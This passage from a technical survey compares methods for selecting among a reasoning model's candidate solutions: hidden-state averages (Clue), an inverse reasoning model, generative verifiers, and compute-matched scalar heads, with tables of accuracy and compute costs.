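The probes in the spilled-energy experiments needed training. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, replace that training with two averages of hidden states. Their method, Clue, works on models that write their reasoning between two markers:

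1. It subtracts the hidden states at the opening marker from those at the closing marker, in every layer. The result, Δ, represents how the reasoning changed the model's internal state.
2. It averages Δ over 10,000 correct solutions and over 10,000 wrong ones.
3. For a new solution, it measures the distance from Δ to each average and predicts the label of the nearer one.

Clue needs labels but no gradient descent. With squared distances, it would be an ordinary linear classifier. If a is the average for correct solutions and b the average for wrong ones,

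‖Δ − b‖² − ‖Δ − a‖² = 2(a − b)·Δ + ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

The right-hand side is a scalar head whose weights and bias come from the averages. Clue uses plain distances averaged over the layers, so its score matches such a head only approximately.

Clue ranks candidates only by their distance to the average for correct solutions. Lower is better, so the distance is an energy by the definition used here, although nobody fitted an energy function. This ranking favours typical correct solutions, so an unusual one may rank low even if it is further still from the average for wrong solutions.

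Liang and colleagues tested Clue on 64 solutions per problem from three models. The problems came from AIME 2024 and 2025, which have 30 each, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Generator and test | Average solution | Majority vote | Clue's first choice | Vote among Clue's top 16 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
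| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris 4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Polaris 4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Polaris 4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
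| DeepSeek 8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

Voting among Clue's 16 top-ranked solutions beat majority voting over all solutions in seven cases and tied in two. The most prominent gain, from 56.7% to 70.0% on AIME, amounts to four problems, and three of the other AIME gains are one problem each. Clue's top-ranked solution alone is less reliable, and for Polaris on GPQA it did worse than a randomly chosen solution.

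DeepConf ranks solutions by the model's confidence in its tokens. It did about as well as Clue with DeepSeek 8B, but it did worse than majority vote in four of six cases with the two smaller models. Clue seems most useful when a model's own probabilities are poor.

Clue's classification results look weaker when compared with always giving the same answer. Clue labeled 81.1% of Polaris's AIME 2024 solutions correctly, but always answering "correct" would have scored 79.2%. On WebInstruct, which covers subjects such as law and finance, Clue scored 60.4% with the 1.5B model, compared with 54.0% for GPT-4o as a judge. The test set seems to contain 1,263 correct and 2,737 wrong solutions, in which case always answering "wrong" would score 68.4%. The balanced averages may explain part of this, since Clue doesn't adjust for how often the model fails.

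How well Clue works also depends on the model's training. For two models trained only by imitating solutions, its ranking barely matched majority vote or did worse. Hidden states from the models trained by reinforcement learning worked better, even when the other two had written the text. Liang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's feedback on wrong answers, but each improvement they highlight amounts to one AIME problem.

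*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the ACL conference, has a more cautious abstract than the preprint. It limits the method to tasks with a reliable test of success and describes "measurable geometric differences", whereas the preprint's abstract called correctness "geometrically separable".

Clue adds almost no computation, because the generator already computes these hidden states. It requires access to them and at least one model that separates correct from wrong reasoning well, whereas EORM needs only the text.

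### The likelihood of the reasoning given the answer

In the Countdown task, a model has to combine four given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 9 with (9 − 5) × 2 × 3. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second language model to take a problem and an answer and write the reasoning that connects them. This model is mainly meant to produce training data, but it can also be used as a verifier.

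The inverse model scores a candidate by computing the average log-probability per token of the candidate's reasoning, given the problem and the candidate's answer. This takes one forward pass and no answer key. The average should be low if the reasoning doesn't fit the answer or resembles reasoning that usually fails.

With the sign reversed, this average is an energy. Part of the training loss raises the likelihood of reasoning from correct solutions. That part alone didn't work well, because the inverse model tended to ignore the short answer. Korman therefore added

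max(0, 1 + E₊ − E₋)

where E₊ is the average energy of a problem's correct solutions and E₋ that of its wrong ones. This is the margin loss from earlier, applied to averages instead of single pairs.

Both the generator and the inverse model are versions of Qwen3 0.6B. The test used 32 solutions per problem and counted only problems with both correct and wrong solutions, because the choice of selector cannot change the result on the others.

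| Selector | Countdown, 3,483 problems | GSM8K, 472 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9 | 76.5 |
| Majority vote | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9 | 69.9 |
| Generator's own log-probability | 75.7 | 63.1 |
| Random choice | 56.1 | 63.8 |

On Countdown, the inverse model had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority vote. A rule that stopped at the first solution the inverse model scored above a threshold reached 96.2% accuracy with only about four solutions per problem, while adaptive majority voting never passed 75.3%.

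Countdown suits this method unusually well. Its answer is a whole expression, which shows most of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is one number. Majority voting may also be at a disadvantage on Countdown, because several different correct expressions can split the vote. A few lines of code can check any Countdown answer exactly, so the task doesn't need a learned verifier.

On GSM8K, the 1.1-point lead is about five problems, which Korman describes as within noise. The two selectors fail on different kinds of problems, though. When correct solutions were in the minority, the inverse model chose correctly 38.3% of the time and the vote 19.3%. When they were in the majority, the inverse model chose correctly 92.7% of the time and the vote 99.7%. Combining the two might work better than using either alone.

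Choosing the answer with the shortest reasoning removed nearly half of majority vote's errors on Countdown, without a scoring model. Length could also explain part of Clue's success, since hidden states at the end of a long derivation may differ from those at the end of a short one. Clue's reranking table doesn't include a shortest-solution baseline.

The inverse model scores a solution using the probabilities of the solution's tokens, a kind of score that Razin and colleagues found sensitive to wording. Korman tested the model only on solutions from the generator it had learned from, where the wording is familiar. The paper also doesn't compare it with a scalar head trained on the same solutions. That experiment would be quick with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and would show whether scoring the reasoning backwards helps.

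### Verifiers that write out a check

All of these scorers process a candidate once and return a number. A generative verifier instead writes an assessment of the solution before scoring it. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. A solution prices the two together at $8 instead of $16. An ordinary verifier gave it a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier recalculated the price, found the mistake and gave it 0.0015.

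The 2024 experiments test two changes separately. In the simpler version, the language model reads the solution and immediately answers "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the score, as in Stambler's search. This amounts to a scalar head that starts from the pretrained output vectors of the two tokens, and, as one might expect, it performed about the same as an ordinary verifier or slightly better.

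The gains were larger when the verifier wrote out a check before answering. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on checks of grade-school problems, which Gemini 1.0 Pro had written with access to a reference solution. The trained verifier doesn't get a reference solution. It normally writes 32 checks per candidate and averages their "Yes" probabilities. With 32 candidates per question, replacing an ordinary verifier with this one raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.1% on elementary mathematics, from 53.0% to 56.1% on college mathematics, and from 50.0% to 53.5% on abstract algebra. On college mathematics, one check per candidate was enough to beat the ordinary verifier.

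This comparison gives the generative verifier much more computation. On MATH, it matched the ordinary verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with only five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. But checking each of those solutions 32 times requires 160 written checks, while the ordinary verifier needs 32 solutions and 32 short forward passes, so generating fewer solutions does not reduce the total computation.

### Equal budgets for heads and written checks

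In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) counted the compute used for both generating and checking solutions. Their ordinary verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small scalar head. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on 11,420 maths problems, each with ten solutions from different models. The generative verifier is Heimdall, which Shi and Jin built from the same 32-billion-parameter model that generated the test solutions.

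The scalar head alone was disappointing. These are accuracies with 32 candidates per problem:

| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest score (best-of-N) | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Mean score minus a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

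Best-of-N was less accurate than majority vote on all three maths tests, and its accuracy levelled off or fell as the pool grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score. The lack of a majority-vote baseline in EORM's results therefore matters, because without it we can't tell whether EORM is more accurate than majority vote.

Combining the scores with the vote fixed the problem. The last rule in the table gives each distinct answer

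mean score − α × log N / (n + 1)

where n is the number of solutions with that answer and α is 0.5. In the pens example, with the earlier made-up logits turned into probabilities, 27 has a mean of 0.44 from three solutions and 12 has 0.82 from one. The penalties are 0.20 and 0.40, so 12 wins by 0.42 to 0.24. Raising α makes the rule behave more like a majority vote.

The weighted vote depends on the constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined. If the weights are σ(−E) and a prompt's energies are all very low, every weight is close to 1 and the result is a plain majority vote. If the energies are all very high, the weights are nearly proportional to exp(−E). Montgomery and colleagues penalize large scores, which keeps the scores centred near zero and the vote between these extremes.

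The costs differ enormously. For 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem:

| Step | Operations | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Score them with the scalar head | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| Write two checks of each | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

With equal compute, the scalar head combined with voting did better on AIME 2025 up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes. Its largest reported lead, 15.3 points, is at 13.8 minutes. In that time, the generative system can write and check only one solution, while the scalar system can choose among about 16. At 15.7 minutes, when the generative system has four solutions, the lead falls to 2.8 points. The generative system catches up when the budget allows about eight solutions with two checks each, and it does better with larger budgets. Once the pool usually contains a correct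 solution, adding more helps less and less, so a more accurate selector becomes worth the extra compute.

The exact crossover point depends on the set-up. Generating two solutions took hardly longer than generating one, but checking one solution twice took 552 seconds, twice the time of a single generation. The two checks may have run one after the other, in which case running them in parallel would help the generative system at short time limits. A lead of 2.8 points on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one problem.

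Montgomery and colleagues also cite Singhi and colleagues, who found that generative verification needed up to eight times the computation of majority voting to match it. The frontier model that beat the learned energy on MuSR made 32 calls per problem to do so.

None of these budget comparisons isolates the effect of writing out a check, because Heimdall has about 20 times as many parameters as the scalar-head verifier and was trained differently. Putting a scalar head on the same 32-billion-parameter model would test that effect. If compute scales with parameter count, scoring with that head would take about 40% as much compute as generating the solutions, while writing one check per solution takes about 155% as much.
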